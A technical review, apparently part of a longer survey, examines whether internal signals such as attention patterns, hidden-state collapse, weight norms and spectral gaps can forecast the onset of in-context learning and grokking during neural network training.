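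Muşat and colleagues date the onset of in-context learning to the moment when all three numbers exceed ½. Because p is always the last to do so, its crossing of ½ coincides with onset by definition and gives no advance warning. A lower threshold on p would give some lead time, but only during the final quick rise. The output weights, o, give a much earlier warning, but their timing relative to onset changes with the context length N. If N doubles, o reaches its threshold twice as late and onset comes about four times as late, so a forecast calibrated at one context length would be off by a factor of about two at the other.

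### Is previous-token attention early or late?

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) had already found this top-down order by experiment in *Birth of a Transformer*. They generated character sequences from the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare, except that each of a few trigger characters had a fixed successor within a sequence, chosen afresh for each sequence. A network could memorise the ordinary pairs but had to find the triggers' successors in the context.

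One study left many of an attention model's weights at their random starting values and examined three matrices, one each for first-layer attention, second-layer attention and the output. Each matrix works as an associative memory that stores pairs of vectors, so multiplying it by one member of a pair gives something close to the other. Each matrix's progress can then be measured as the fraction of the pairs needed by the finished circuit that it already retrieves correctly. For the first layer, the pairs are positions and their predecessors. For the second, they are trigger characters and the traces that the first layer leaves of them.

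Bietti and colleagues froze different matrices for the first 300 training steps. When they froze the output matrix, the attention matrices learned nothing. The output matrix still learned its pairs when they froze the attention matrices, although predictions stayed poor. With the other layer frozen, the second layer was easier to train than the first, but training both together worked better still.

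The first layer learned to attend to the preceding token much faster in the first 64 positions than in the rest of the 256-character sequence. Bietti and colleagues think this is because the head is needed only at a trigger's first appearance, which usually comes early. A previous-token score averaged over all positions would therefore rise later than one restricted to early positions.

The memory measure can also be misleading, because a measure built around an expected mechanism can fall while the ability itself stays intact. When all layers were trained together, including one that stored the ordinary letter pairs, the output measure rose early but later declined, apparently because that layer had begun to use signals from the induction head.

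Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, analyse a similar circuit in the opposite order, with previous-token attention first. Each sequence in their task comes from a new table of probabilities that one token follows another, and the network must estimate the relevant row from the context. They prove that gradient descent finds the right attention patterns.

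However, their training procedure largely determines the order. It fixes the output weights in their final form and initializes the second layer with a small multiple, β₀, of the correct matching pattern. It then trains only the first layer until it finishes, and then only the second. The gradient on the first layer is proportional to β₀, so if β₀ were zero, the first layer would not learn at all. They also trained fuller networks in which all the layers could learn together, and the weights ended in the same pattern, but the order in which they formed cannot be inferred from the final weights.

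Nichani and colleagues' proof explains how the first layer learns to attend to the preceding token. During training, attention to each earlier position grows according to how much the token there reveals about the current one. Tokens further back influence the current token only through its immediate predecessor, so the predecessor reveals the most and attention to it grows fastest. The proof gives no evidence about when this pattern would begin to form if all parts of the model were trained together.

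| Model | Order of growth | Where the order comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Zucchet and colleagues, one attention pattern | Output, then attention | Follows from the training equations |
| Reddy, reduced loss | Output, match, previous-token attention | Follows from the reduced loss |
| Muşat and colleagues, three numbers | Output, match, previous-token attention | Proved for a start at zero |
| Bietti and colleagues, three matrices | Output, match, previous-token attention | Freezing experiments; their theorem takes one step per matrix in this order |
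| Nichani and colleagues, two attention matrices | Previous-token attention, then match | Set by the training procedure |

The evidence that the output grows first is therefore stronger than the evidence for either order of the two attention patterns. In Reddy's full network, previous-token attention and attention to the correct label appeared together at the jump. Zucchet and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers to recall a value paired with a key earlier in the sequence, and found that both attention layers formed together. The match may well start first, as the proof requires, but the lead is too small to be useful.

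These results don't rule out an early previous-token signal in language models. Howe's previous-token alarm came hundreds of steps before onset, but it used a low threshold, whereas the proof uses the time at which each part passes ½. The data may be a more important difference. In these artificial tasks, attending to the preceding token doesn't help until the rest of the circuit can use the result. In ordinary text, as in Howe's artificial language, it helps by itself, so the signal's timing may reflect the statistics of the text as well as the circuit's progress.

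### How long the plateau lasts

Solvable models can also give the length of the plateau from the settings of the run. For their two-number model, Zucchet and colleagues derive the time until the loss has fallen by a fraction ε:

plateau = (T√d/2) ln(ε T√d)

The linear equations behind this formula stop holding once attention sharpens, so the formula predicts how the plateau scales better than it predicts the plateau's exact length. In simulations, plateau length scaled as T^0.99 × d^0.49, so doubling the sequence length T nearly doubles the plateau, and doubling the dimension d lengthens it by about 40%. If the relevant vector appears B times in the sequence, the plateau shrinks by nearly a factor of B, because evenly spread attention picks up B times as much of that vector.

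The exponents do not carry over to other networks. In a standard two-layer transformer trained with the Adam optimiser, they became 0.80 for sequence length and 1.29 for dimension. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent made learning much slower and more sensitive to task difficulty. In the recall task, the time to reach 5% accuracy grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that this exponent is so high because two attention patterns have to form jointly. Muşat and colleagues reported a similar scaling, N², for a different network and definition of onset.

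*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) solves a case in which no quantity can start growing by itself. Each sequence contains pairs of x and y, where y is a weighted sum of the entries of x, with new weights for each sequence. The network sees a new x and must predict its y. Each pair occupies one position, so the task needs no previous-token head. The attention is linear, meaning it leaves out softmax, the step that normally turns scores into shares adding up to 1.

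Attention scores normally come from two sets of weights, which produce keys and queries. If a single matrix replaces both, the network is mathematically equivalent to a two-layer linear network whose inputs are products of three numbers from the sequence. Training from small weights then gives one plateau and one abrupt drop. The time to leave the plateau is about

plateau = (τ/‖Λ²‖) ln(1/w₀)

where τ now sets the speed of training, w₀ is the initial size of a layer's weights, and ‖Λ²‖ is the overall size of the square of the matrix Λ, which holds the variances and correlations of the entries of x. Starting from 0.001 instead of 0.01 makes the plateau half as long again. Starting from exactly zero would make it last for ever, whereas the models of Zucchet and Muşat leave zero without difficulty. The difference is whether some part gets a push on its own. Here the value weights, which determine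 what attention passes on, and the attention weights are coupled like the two parts of the product model, so neither leads.

The drop is still predictable in principle. When the entries of x are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Zhang and colleagues give the strength of the in-context prediction as an exact function of time. This strength grows exponentially during the plateau, so an observer who could measure it precisely enough could extrapolate it as in the product model.

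With separate key and query weights, as in real transformers, the loss instead falls in several steps, with a plateau before each. At each step, the key weights of one head align with a new direction of variation in x, beginning with the direction in which x varies most. Halfway through this process, the network does in-context regression using only the directions it has found so far. The measured onset therefore depends heavily on which drop in loss crosses the threshold. One could track the process by measuring the angle between each head's key weights and the main directions of variation in x.

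Zhang and colleagues also saw both patterns with softmax attention, so the single drop is not just a product of linear attention. Barez and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the same staircase explains how heads specialise in realistic transformers.

### Jumps with the amount of data

A very different theory suggests that there may be no detectable sign before copying appears. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a single attention head that must output the preceding token at every position, which is the job of a previous-token head. They used Bayesian statistics to work out which attention pattern is most probable given P training sequences and a prior preference for small weights, and did not follow training over time.

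The calculation boils down to two order parameters, which are numbers that summarise the state of the whole system. One, c₁, measures attention spread evenly over the sequence, and the other, c_G, measures attention to the preceding token:

attention matrix = c₁ × (even pattern) + c_G × (previous-token pattern)

where each pattern is scaled to the same overall size.

For linear attention with 25-token sequences and a vocabulary of five, the theory predicts three regimes. Below about 23 training sequences, the favoured network ignores the context. Above that, c₁ rises continuously from zero. Around 322 sequences, c_G starts to take over, and attention shifts gradually from the even pattern to the previous-token pattern. With softmax, the favoured network attends evenly from the beginning, then jumps to copying at about 300 sequences. Networks trained with Adam on different amounts of data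 closely matched these predictions.

The jump happens because two attention patterns are each a local optimum, with worse patterns between them, and more data improves the copying pattern until it is better than the even one. Lavie and colleagues conclude that softmax attention gives "no precursor signal" and that the onset of copying is intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities. They contrast this with linear attention, where the transition is continuous and growing fluctuations should appear before it.

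The conclusion is too strong if it refers to a single training run. P is the number of training sequences, and each value of P describes a separate network after training. A jump at P = 300 means that a network trained on slightly more than 300 sequences ends up with a very different pattern from one trained on slightly fewer. Each network's weights still change step by step during training and may pass through intermediate patterns. Lavie and colleagues treat which pattern is favoured and whether an optimiser reaches it as separate questions, and they note that training is not simply gradient descent on their function.

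The theory implies that someone who trained a series of models on increasing amounts of data and extrapolated the previous-token score of the finished models could miss the jump entirely. But the critical amount of data can still be calculated in advance. For long sequences under softmax, it grows roughly as L(ln L)², where L is the sequence length. When a language model trains on fresh text, the amount of data grows with the number of training steps, so the competition between patterns could matter there too. Working out how would require a theory that covers how the model changes during training and, as Lavie and colleagues say, includes a second layer.

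### Which signals carry over

The most widely supported prediction is that the output side grows early. It holds in every model here where all the parts train together and evenly spread attention already gives a partial answer. It is also the easiest to test without the finished weights, because Reddy's context-label accuracy depends only on the network's predictions. A language-model equivalent would be the total probability a model gives to tokens that have already appeared in a sequence of random tokens.

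That measure would be a poor predictor by itself. A one-layer network can learn to favour tokens from its context by attending evenly to all of them, but it never forms an induction circuit, so the measure would rise without the capability appearing. Even in networks that do form the circuit, the output weights can mature so early that they are little help in predicting when the capability will appear.

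Later signals depend more on each model's simplifications. Previous-token attention develops last when it has no other use and first when the training procedure forces it to. Its growth could follow a power of time, as in Reddy's loss, or an exponential, as with the interdependent weights in Zhang and colleagues' model, and a forecaster should extend a different curve in each case. The number of drops in the loss also changes when keys and queries have separate weights.

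Many language models use the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them at the output, a practice called weight tying. Reddy points out that this may align the output weights with the right answers from the first step and make the slow phase unnecessary. In such a model, the output signal that would otherwise grow first could already be present before training begins, leaving only the attention patterns to track.

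## What changes in attention maps, hidden states and outputs during the plateau?

A few numbers describe the whole network in the solvable models, but not in ordinary transformers. Anyone with a checkpoint can still examine where a transformer's heads attend, what the model outputs, and how similar its hidden states (the lists of numbers it keeps at each position) are. In small networks, all three change while the loss is still nearly flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, measured them together, then altered the attention during training to test whether it was delaying the drop in loss.

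### Sums of neighbouring numbers

Their main task is a moving-window sum. The network reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16, followed by a separator, and must write 16 numbers. The first output copies the first input. Each later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs modulo 17. With only four inputs, it would look like this:

- Inputs: 5, 9, 14, 2
- Outputs: 5, 14, 6, 16

The third output is 6 because 9 + 14 = 23 and 23 − 17 = 6. Like induction, the task requires the network to retrieve particular tokens from its context, though it doesn't need an induction circuit.

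The transformer has one layer with one attention head, followed by an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Earlier work had blamed softmax for such plateaus, so Gopalani and Hu used linear attention to rule out that explanation. A softmax version had an even longer plateau. Every training step used 256 new sequences, so the network could not succeed by memorising answers.

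The network soon learned to copy the first number, but the loss then stayed high before falling suddenly. After the drop, the head attended at each output to just the one or two inputs it needed. Gopalani and Hu therefore tracked how much of the attention already fell on those positions:

attention progress = (sum of |A(i, j)| over the needed pairs) / (sum of |A(i, j)| over all pairs)

A pair (i, j) is needed if the output computed at position i depends on the token at position j. Attention progress uses absolute values because linear attention can be negative. If a head gives 0.6 and 0.4 to two needed positions, and 0.5 and −0.5 to two others, its attention progress at that output is 1.0/2.0, or 0.5. Equal attention to every position would give a value below 0.1 on the full task.

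They also tracked two signs of degenerate behaviour:

- Repetition rate = the share of outputs that equal the next output. In correct answers, this is only about 6%.
- Hidden-state similarity = the average cosine of the angle between the final hidden states at different output positions, leaving out the first. It is 1 when they all point in the same direction.

Repetition in the outputs and cosine similarity between hidden states were both low at the start of training but rose quickly. Within about 50 steps, the network repeated its output at roughly 80% of positions, and similarity reached about 0.95, an angle of only 18 degrees. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but attention progress rose noticeably while repetition and similarity began to decline. Attention progress eventually reached nearly 0.8.

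Gopalani and Hu identified this early movement in hindsight. They set no thresholds for an alarm or for onset, so their results give no lead time to compare with Howe's. Repetition and similarity are also awkward to use as alarms because both are low before and after the plateau. A rule that triggers whenever similarity is below 0.9 would go off at the first step, so it should trigger only when similarity falls back below 0.9 after rising above it.

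### What repetition and collapse indicate

The near-parallel hidden states, which Gopalani and Hu call representation collapse, arise in the attention layer. The states at different positions were distinct just before that layer, but just after it they were almost parallel and had much larger norms. A plausible reason is that an untrained head adds nearly the same mixture to every position, which outweighs the differences between them. Gopalani and Hu do not settle the cause, but they offer evidence that repetition is easy to learn. When the correct answer was the first input repeated 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau, and a single training step raised similarity to about 0.5.

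The repetition rate depends heavily on the task. In one variant, the network had to write running totals modulo 17. The inputs were never zero, so neighbouring totals always differed, and the repetition rate hardly rose during training. But the network still used only a few distinct numbers in each answer, and similarity reached 0.8. A monitor that counted only adjacent repeats would have missed the degenerate phase.

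A fall in repetition may also precede only a partial solution. In another task, the network had to reorder its inputs according to instructions in the sequence. Repetition had fallen by step 100, but the network then began writing the right tokens in the wrong order. The fall would have correctly signalled a change in behaviour, but it would have been too optimistic as a forecast of the full solution.

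### Changing the attention while the network trains

Gopalani and Hu tested whether slow attention learning causes the plateau by multiplying the attention on the needed positions by a constant throughout training. In other runs, they fixed some weights at their final values from an earlier run and trained the rest from scratch.

| Change | Loss plateau | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | Long | Similarity peaks near 0.95 |
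| Needed attention × 10 | Shorter | Brief peak near 0.6 |
| Needed attention × 0.5 or × 0.2 | Longer | Stay collapsed for longer |
| Final embeddings and attention pattern | Mostly gone | Similarity reaches about 0.45 |
| Same, plus the rest of the attention layer | Mostly gone, slightly faster learning | Similarity reaches about 0.15 |
| Final MLP | Still substantial | Still collapse |
| Final embeddings and output layer | Still substantial | Still collapse |

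Supplying the attention pattern meant also fixing the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens and positions at the input), but the last row shows that fixing the embeddings alone doesn't remove the plateau. Multiplying the needed attention by 10 also worked when the change began at step 25, 50 or 75, and similarity then dropped immediately.

These experiments address part of Singh and colleagues' objection to progress measures, because the interventions take place during training instead of on saved checkpoints. They support a causal role for attention on this task. It is harder to interpret why the finished MLP didn't help. An MLP trained alongside one attention layer may need inputs in a format that a new attention layer does not yet produce. Singh and colleagues found a similar problem with frozen first-layer weights.

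The result also seems to conflict with their clamping experiment, in which a perfect previous-token pattern barely shortened the plateau. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. A moving-window sum needs only one attention pattern to fetch all its inputs. In an induction circuit, the second layer still has to find the match and copy the answer even if the first layer attends perfectly, so progress in the first layer's attention is a smaller part of what the model has to learn.

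Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the intervention with softmax attention in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. In one task, the networks predicted the next colours in a row of cells, where each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Longer rows produced longer plateaus, consistent with the theories of plateau length, and with 512 cells the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers raised the attention scores for the three relevant cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps regardless of row length.

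### The same signs in language models

Gopalani and Hu looked for repetition and collapse in early checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They had each model generate eight tokens for each of 100 science questions and compared the tokens' hidden states. Average similarity began between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many of the answers were a single repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, to about 0.43 at step 600, the next one.

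They did not test whether attention progress comes before a new ability in these models. Nor did they compare the end of the collapse with the onset of in-context learning, and there is reason to doubt that the two are closely linked. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found an early collapse in the same two families using a different measure, the effective rank:

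effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of the variation among hidden states that lies along the k-th independent direction. If the variation is spread equally over 100 directions, the effective rank is 100, and if it all lies along one, the effective rank is 1. Li and colleagues computed the effective rank across the last tokens of many different texts, while Gopalani and Hu compared positions within one answer.

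The effective rank fell rapidly while the learning rate was still ramping up, then grew two- to threefold. As it grew, the models' predictions matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training data increasingly closely. A model can learn many of those frequencies without an induction circuit. The growth in rank may therefore be a sign of general early learning, and a forecast based on it could well give a false positive for a one-layer transformer, which never acquires induction.

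Attention progress is more specific, but it requires knowing the solution's attention map in advance. Gopalani and Hu could write the map down because they had designed the task. Baherwani and colleagues point out that predicting natural language has no single correct map. Induction is an exception because researchers know which positions the finished circuit will need to attend to. The previous-token and prefix-matching scores measure how much attention goes to those positions, so they are the same kind of measure as attention progress. Researchers cannot compute an equivalent score for a capability whose mechanism is unknown.

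Probing hidden states is similarly difficult for an unfamiliar capability, because there is no list of features to look for. For a known algorithm, features that resemble its steps are natural candidates. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) probed transformers on ten algorithmic tasks and found that the models learned some internal features while the loss was stagnant. Disrupting a single learned feature could severely damage performance, so at least some features mattered to the answer.

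One alternative is the entropy of a head's attention, which is high when attention is widely spread and low when it is concentrated. It can be computed without knowing the correct positions. Baherwani and colleagues tracked it in a one-layer network that had to combine three particular bits of its input for each output bit. The entropy of two heads fell sharply as the loss dropped between steps 2,500 and 3,000, so in this example entropy was a coincident indicator. It could also mislead in language models, because many heads come to concentrate on the first token of every text. Baherwani and colleagues had to exclude such heads from their analysis of Pythia.

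That analysis covered ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. For a given prompt, the researchers found the first checkpoint that ranked the correct next token highest. They then ran the preceding checkpoint with some of its attention maps replaced by those from the successful one. On tasks such as continuing a repeated string, replacing the maps of 16 heads recovered most of the missing probability for the correct token. Two of the influential heads had changed from nearly even attention to previous-token and copying patterns.

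The rest of the network must therefore have been mostly able to use those patterns one checkpoint earlier. This fits the prediction from solvable models that the output side develops before attention. The evidence is weaker because the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt. Most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the comparison also cannot show whether attention began to change before the answer did.

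An older experiment gave the opposite result. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a network to fill in missing entries in tables of numbers, and the loss fell suddenly at about step 15,000. When they put the attention weights from the end of training into the network from step 4,000, the error on missing entries stayed at about 0.22. Either the other layers had not trained enough that long before the drop, or the transplanted weights were incompatible with the way the earlier network represented its data.

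### Four measures of one event

Like the onset threshold, the choice of outcome measure can change the apparent lead. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, a study mainly of how a run's settings affect timing, compared four measures in a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights. One was the highest prefix-matching score of any head. The other three use the same repeated random sequences:

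- Logit attribution = for the best head, the share of its direct push towards tokens in the sequence that favours the correct next token. It leaves out any effect that passes through later layers.
- Mean rank = the average position of the correct token when the model's predictions are sorted from most to least probable.
- Accuracy = the share of positions in the second copy where the correct token ranks first.

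All four measures changed abruptly at around the same time, but accuracy rose slightly later than the others because it counts a prediction only when the correct token ranks first. If the correct token climbed from last to second among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens at every position, the mean rank would improve almost as much as it can, while accuracy would remain zero. A researcher who compared prefix matching with accuracy alone would report that the internal signal changed first, even though the model's predictions had already been improving.

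The gap between onset by prefix matching and onset by accuracy also varies. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for onset under each measure, using 35 models. At the settings of this GPT-2 run, the formulas predict onset at about 10,000 updates by prefix matching and 48,000 by accuracy, a much wider gap than the slight delay the paper describes in the run itself. At the much larger batch size and context length used for Pythia, they predict about 410 and 450 updates. The fits are too uncertain to give exact figures, but they suggest that a lead over accuracy in one configuration may nearly vanish in another.

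With a batch size of 512, the model appeared to have failed to learn the task, judging by accuracy, but its mean rank improved abruptly. An alarm from prefix matching in that run would count as false if judged by accuracy but correct if judged by mean rank.

The same problem affects the early signal in *Marginals Before Conditionals*. In its task, each input has several possible answers, and a short code selects the right one. The signal is the increase in loss when the codes are shuffled among examples. It counted as present once it exceeded 0.1 nats, whereas the drop in loss counted only once the loss had fallen to half its plateau value, a drop of about 1.5 nats with 20 possible answers. The signal came first, but both quantities measure how well the network uses the code, and the signal had a much lower threshold. Most of those runs also used a single seed.

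A fairer test would compare an internal signal with the most sensitive behavioural measure available, such as mean rank or a copy advantage of 0.1 nats. If the signal still changed first, a behavioural measure that detects onset late could not explain its lead.

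## Do weight norms and weight spectra give a warning?

To forecast a capability whose mechanism is unknown, researchers would need a signal that doesn't depend on knowing where attention heads should attend. The norms and spectra of the weight matrices are obvious candidates, since researchers can compute them from a checkpoint without running the model on any text. However, nearly all the evidence that they give a warning comes from studies of grokking rather than in-context learning.

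### The size and shape of a weight matrix

The weight norm measures size:

‖W‖ = √(sum of the squares of all the weights)

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another and stretches some inputs more than others. Its singular values measure this stretching. The largest is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. The second is the greatest factor among inputs at right angles to the one stretched most, and so on. The full set of singular values is the spectrum, and a spectral gap is the difference (sometimes the ratio) between two neighbouring singular values.

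A matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has a norm of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16, and the gap between its singular values is 2. If training changed both values to about 2.24, the norm would stay the same but the gap would fall to 0.

The product model gives a reason to expect weight norms to grow before the loss falls, because the norm of its two weights, √2 × u, grows throughout the plateau. A circuit that moves information along a few directions might likewise enlarge a few singular values before the loss falls. But a real network has many other weights, and their changes could easily hide those of one circuit.

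Grokking is a favourable case for such signals because the network has already fitted its training data, so it is learning little else, and because most experiments use strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. A language model, by contrast, learns many things at once, mostly from text it hasn't seen before.

### The weight norm as a clock

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks without attention on addition modulo a prime number. The weight norm rose while the network memorised, peaked near step 340, and then fell under weight decay. The networks generalised during this fall, at nearly the same norm each time. With a modulus of 59, that norm was between 54.8 and 56.4, whether the network trained on 30% or 65% of the possible sums. In another set of runs, varying the learning rate tenfold changed the time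 of grokking sevenfold, but changed the norm at grokking by less than 1%.

It seems a forecaster could use this threshold by tracking the norm as it falls and extrapolating to the critical value. They would need to recalibrate that value for each set-up, because it rose from 49 to 63 as weight decay weakened and also grew with the modulus. Even if the critical norm is known precisely, the predicted time may still be imprecise, since a slowly falling norm can take many steps to change by 1%.

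To test whether the network needs to reach the critical norm to generalise, Truong and colleagues waited until it had memorised the training data, then kept the norm fixed by rescaling all the weights after every step. With this modulus, the network generalised at every norm they tried, but at very different times.

| Norm held at | Median grokking step, learning rate 0.001 | Median grokking step, learning rate 0.008 |
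|---|---|---|
| 0.85 × critical | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 × critical | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 × critical | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 × critical | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Over most of this range the time follows

grokking time ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

where ρ is the held norm divided by the critical norm. Raising the norm by a tenth of the critical value roughly doubles the wait. The rescaling itself wasn't responsible, because holding the norm at its natural value caused no delay. A single rescaling also had little effect, since the norm soon drifted back.

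The norm therefore controls the pace of grokking in these networks, but reaching a particular value doesn't trigger it. A network whose norm is held can generalise without the norm ever crossing the critical value, so a forecaster waiting for that crossing would miss it. False alarms are also hard to identify. In the slowest condition, no run generalised within 20,000 steps, so Truong and colleagues had at first concluded from shorter runs that a high norm prevented grokking.

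*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) gives further evidence that the norm measures the pace of progress towards generalisation. Across 14 configurations with a real delay between memorising and generalising, the norm at memorisation had almost no relation to the time of grokking (rank correlation 0.06), but configurations whose norm shrank faster grokked sooner.

Normalisation layers weaken the link between weight norm and grokking. Most transformers contain these layers, which rescale the hidden states to a standard size and so largely cancel the effect of scaling the weights before them. When Truong and colleagues added them to a one-layer attention model, the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% across amounts of training data. Only the norm of the output matrix, which comes after the last rescaling, stayed fairly constant. With these layers, holding any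 one group of weights at a high norm delayed grokking by a factor of about two at most. Without them, the exponential delay returned and was even steeper.

### Does the order of two training steps matter?

Yongzhong Xu has published a series of papers on a different signal, which measures the curvature of the loss landscape. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, takes two batches of training data, A and B, and compares the weights after a step on A then B with the weights after a step on B then A. The difference, scaled by the sizes of the two steps, is the commutator defect:

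defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the weights after taking the two steps in each order, η is the step size, and g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches. If the gradients were the same at every point on the loss landscape, the order would make no difference and the defect would be zero. On a curved landscape, the first step changes the gradient used for the second.

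In two-layer transformers learning arithmetic modulo 97, the defect began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation, which came at roughly step 1,900 to 3,400. The defect also grew 30- to 50-fold on two control operations on which the network never generalised, so its growth alone cannot distinguish a run that will generalise from one that won't.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) extended the test to SCAN, where the model translates commands into sequences of actions, and Dyck, where it tracks how deeply parentheses are nested. The alarm triggers when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early level. On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The alarm triggered before grokking in 11 of those 12, by 800 to 112,000 steps, and never triggered in the other.

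These leads are far longer than those of previous-token attention, but the alarm gives little information about when generalisation will arrive. Each pair in the table gives the alarm step and then the grokking step for one seed.

| Task and learning rate | Seed 42 | Seed 137 | Seed 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000 → 1,800 | 1,500 → 16,000 | 1,500 → 4,000 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 → 2,900 | 200 → 4,400 | 200 → 7,500 |
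| Dyck, 0.0001 | 13,500 → 29,000 | 1,000 → 44,000 | 9,000 → 32,000 |

Two SCAN runs with the same alarm step grokked 12,000 steps apart. In the last row, the run that grokked latest had the earliest alarm.

Xu fits the SCAN results with the formula lead = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18, which explains 99% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. Such a close fit is unsurprising when alarms come very early, because the lead is the grokking step minus the alarm step and so nearly equals the grokking step itself. For the slowest run, which grokked at step 115,000, the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before training began.

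The lead here also depends on how onset is defined. For seed 42 on Dyck at the higher learning rate, it is 2,700 steps if grokking requires 98% accuracy on three evaluations in a row, but only 400 steps if grokking requires just a first crossing of 95%.

Xu also reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay. Xu's evidence is that none of the six grokked, but the false-positive rate depends on whether the warning signal appeared in those runs.

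Interventions do link the measured geometry to learning. Removing the part of each gradient outside the main directions of training delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. Increasing the defect sped up grokking on Dyck but made no difference on modular arithmetic.

### The spectrum of recent updates

Xu also examined the spectra of the attention matrices and of the changes that training makes to them. For the attention matrices, the timing of spectral changes relative to grokking depended on the task. In modular arithmetic, the two largest singular values became nearly equal before grokking, and the gap between them widened as the network generalised. On SCAN and Dyck, the gap was still small at grokking and kept widening long afterwards, so it would have given no warning.

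The update spectrum describes how the weights are changing during training. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) computes it from the 20 most recent updates to the attention weights by finding the main directions they share. If the updates all point the same way, one direction dominates. The signal is a narrowing gap between the second and third values of this spectrum, which Xu interprets as training concentrating on fewer directions.

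Across 36 runs on modular arithmetic, the gap fell 15- to 110-fold in all 12 runs that grokked. Only one of the 24 controls showed a comparable fall. However, 18 of those controls had no weight decay, whereas every run that grokked did. Among the six controls with the same weight decay as the runs that grokked, one showed the fall. The comparison is also between early values and values from after grokking, so it classifies completed runs and does not forecast grokking. In one modular arithmetic run that Xu describes elsewhere, the gap collapsed at step 1,400 and the network generalised at step 3,100.

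Weight decay is a serious confounder because it can shape the update spectrum directly. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) separates the contributions of the gradient and weight decay to each update. The gradient supplied 88–98% of the movement along the leading direction before grokking, but weight decay supplied 95–99.8% of it at grokking. When Xu turned weight decay off after a Dyck network had generalised, accuracy stayed at 97% while the norm grew to more than twice its usual size. The weights can evidently change a great deal without the capability changing, and controls without weight decay can't show whether a spectral signal tracks changes in the weights or in the capability.

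The evidence from language models is weaker still. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, followed a 51-million-weight model trained on simple stories, and a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model during late pretraining and fine-tuning. In the smaller model, a spectral ratio lagged the validation loss by one checkpoint when computed from 10 successive updates, but led it by one checkpoint when computed from 20. A similar reversal occurred in GPT-2. Whether the ratio leads or lags therefore depends on how many updates the analyst chooses to include, and Xu concludes that at this scale it has no practical advantage over the validation loss itself. Xu compared the ratio with that loss, not with the onset of in-context learning.

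### What survived in 466 grokking runs

Before turning to language models, Howe tested such signals much more harshly on a benchmark of 466 runs. Some runs trained transformers on modular arithmetic, and others trained simpler networks to recognise handwritten digits. Interventions on the networks' internal representations and weight norms changed the time of generalisation by up to about 100-fold. Some interventions held the weight norm fixed, so it no longer tracked generalisation as it normally does.

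Howe chose thresholds using only the training runs and allowed false alarms in at most 5% of runs that never generalised. Under familiar conditions, a forecaster combining several measures, including the norm, gave a median lead of 10,400 steps on new seeds, or 60% of the delay before generalisation. In a preregistered test on fresh runs, the lead was 18,000 steps.

Howe then calibrated the forecasters on ordinary runs and tested them on runs with interventions. The median lead of the weight norm fell to zero, because the interventions held the norm at values where ordinary runs never generalise. Truong and colleagues' experiment showed that a network can still generalise at such a norm, but at a different time, so a norm forecaster calibrated on ordinary runs fails here. The combined forecaster also failed, because it had learned to use the norm to rule out false alarms and now ruled out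 correct ones.

A simple probe of what the network had learned did better, keeping a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it gave false alarms in runs that resembled successful ones and never generalised. No forecaster stayed within the 5% limit on the modular arithmetic runs, where some networks formed all the expected structure and still failed. Those failed runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before generalising.

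The norm was still useful as a supplement to the content probe. Howe used the probe to detect progress and the norm to check whether conditions allowed that progress to continue. The range of norms at which generalisation was possible came from earlier experiments and was not fitted to the data. The combined test kept a lead of 12,400 steps under the same interventions and missed no run that generalised.

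A label-free spectral probe initially looked best, with a lead of 34,200 steps on validation runs, but it failed its preregistered confirmation. It gave false alarms on new runs that could not generalise, and closer analysis showed that it was largely detecting whether Howe had applied an intervention. None of Xu's signals has had a comparable test, so their long leads deserve the same suspicion.

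### A ratio computed from hidden states

In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) proposes another label-free signal, based on the hidden states instead of the weights. It is meant to show when those states have spread out enough to divide into clusters.

A small auxiliary model tries to describe the hidden states as several round clusters of equal width. Its precision, β, is one divided by the square of that width, so narrower clusters have a higher β. At first all the cluster centres can sit together at the average hidden state. That arrangement becomes unstable when β exceeds

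β_c = 1 / (largest variance of the hidden states in any direction)

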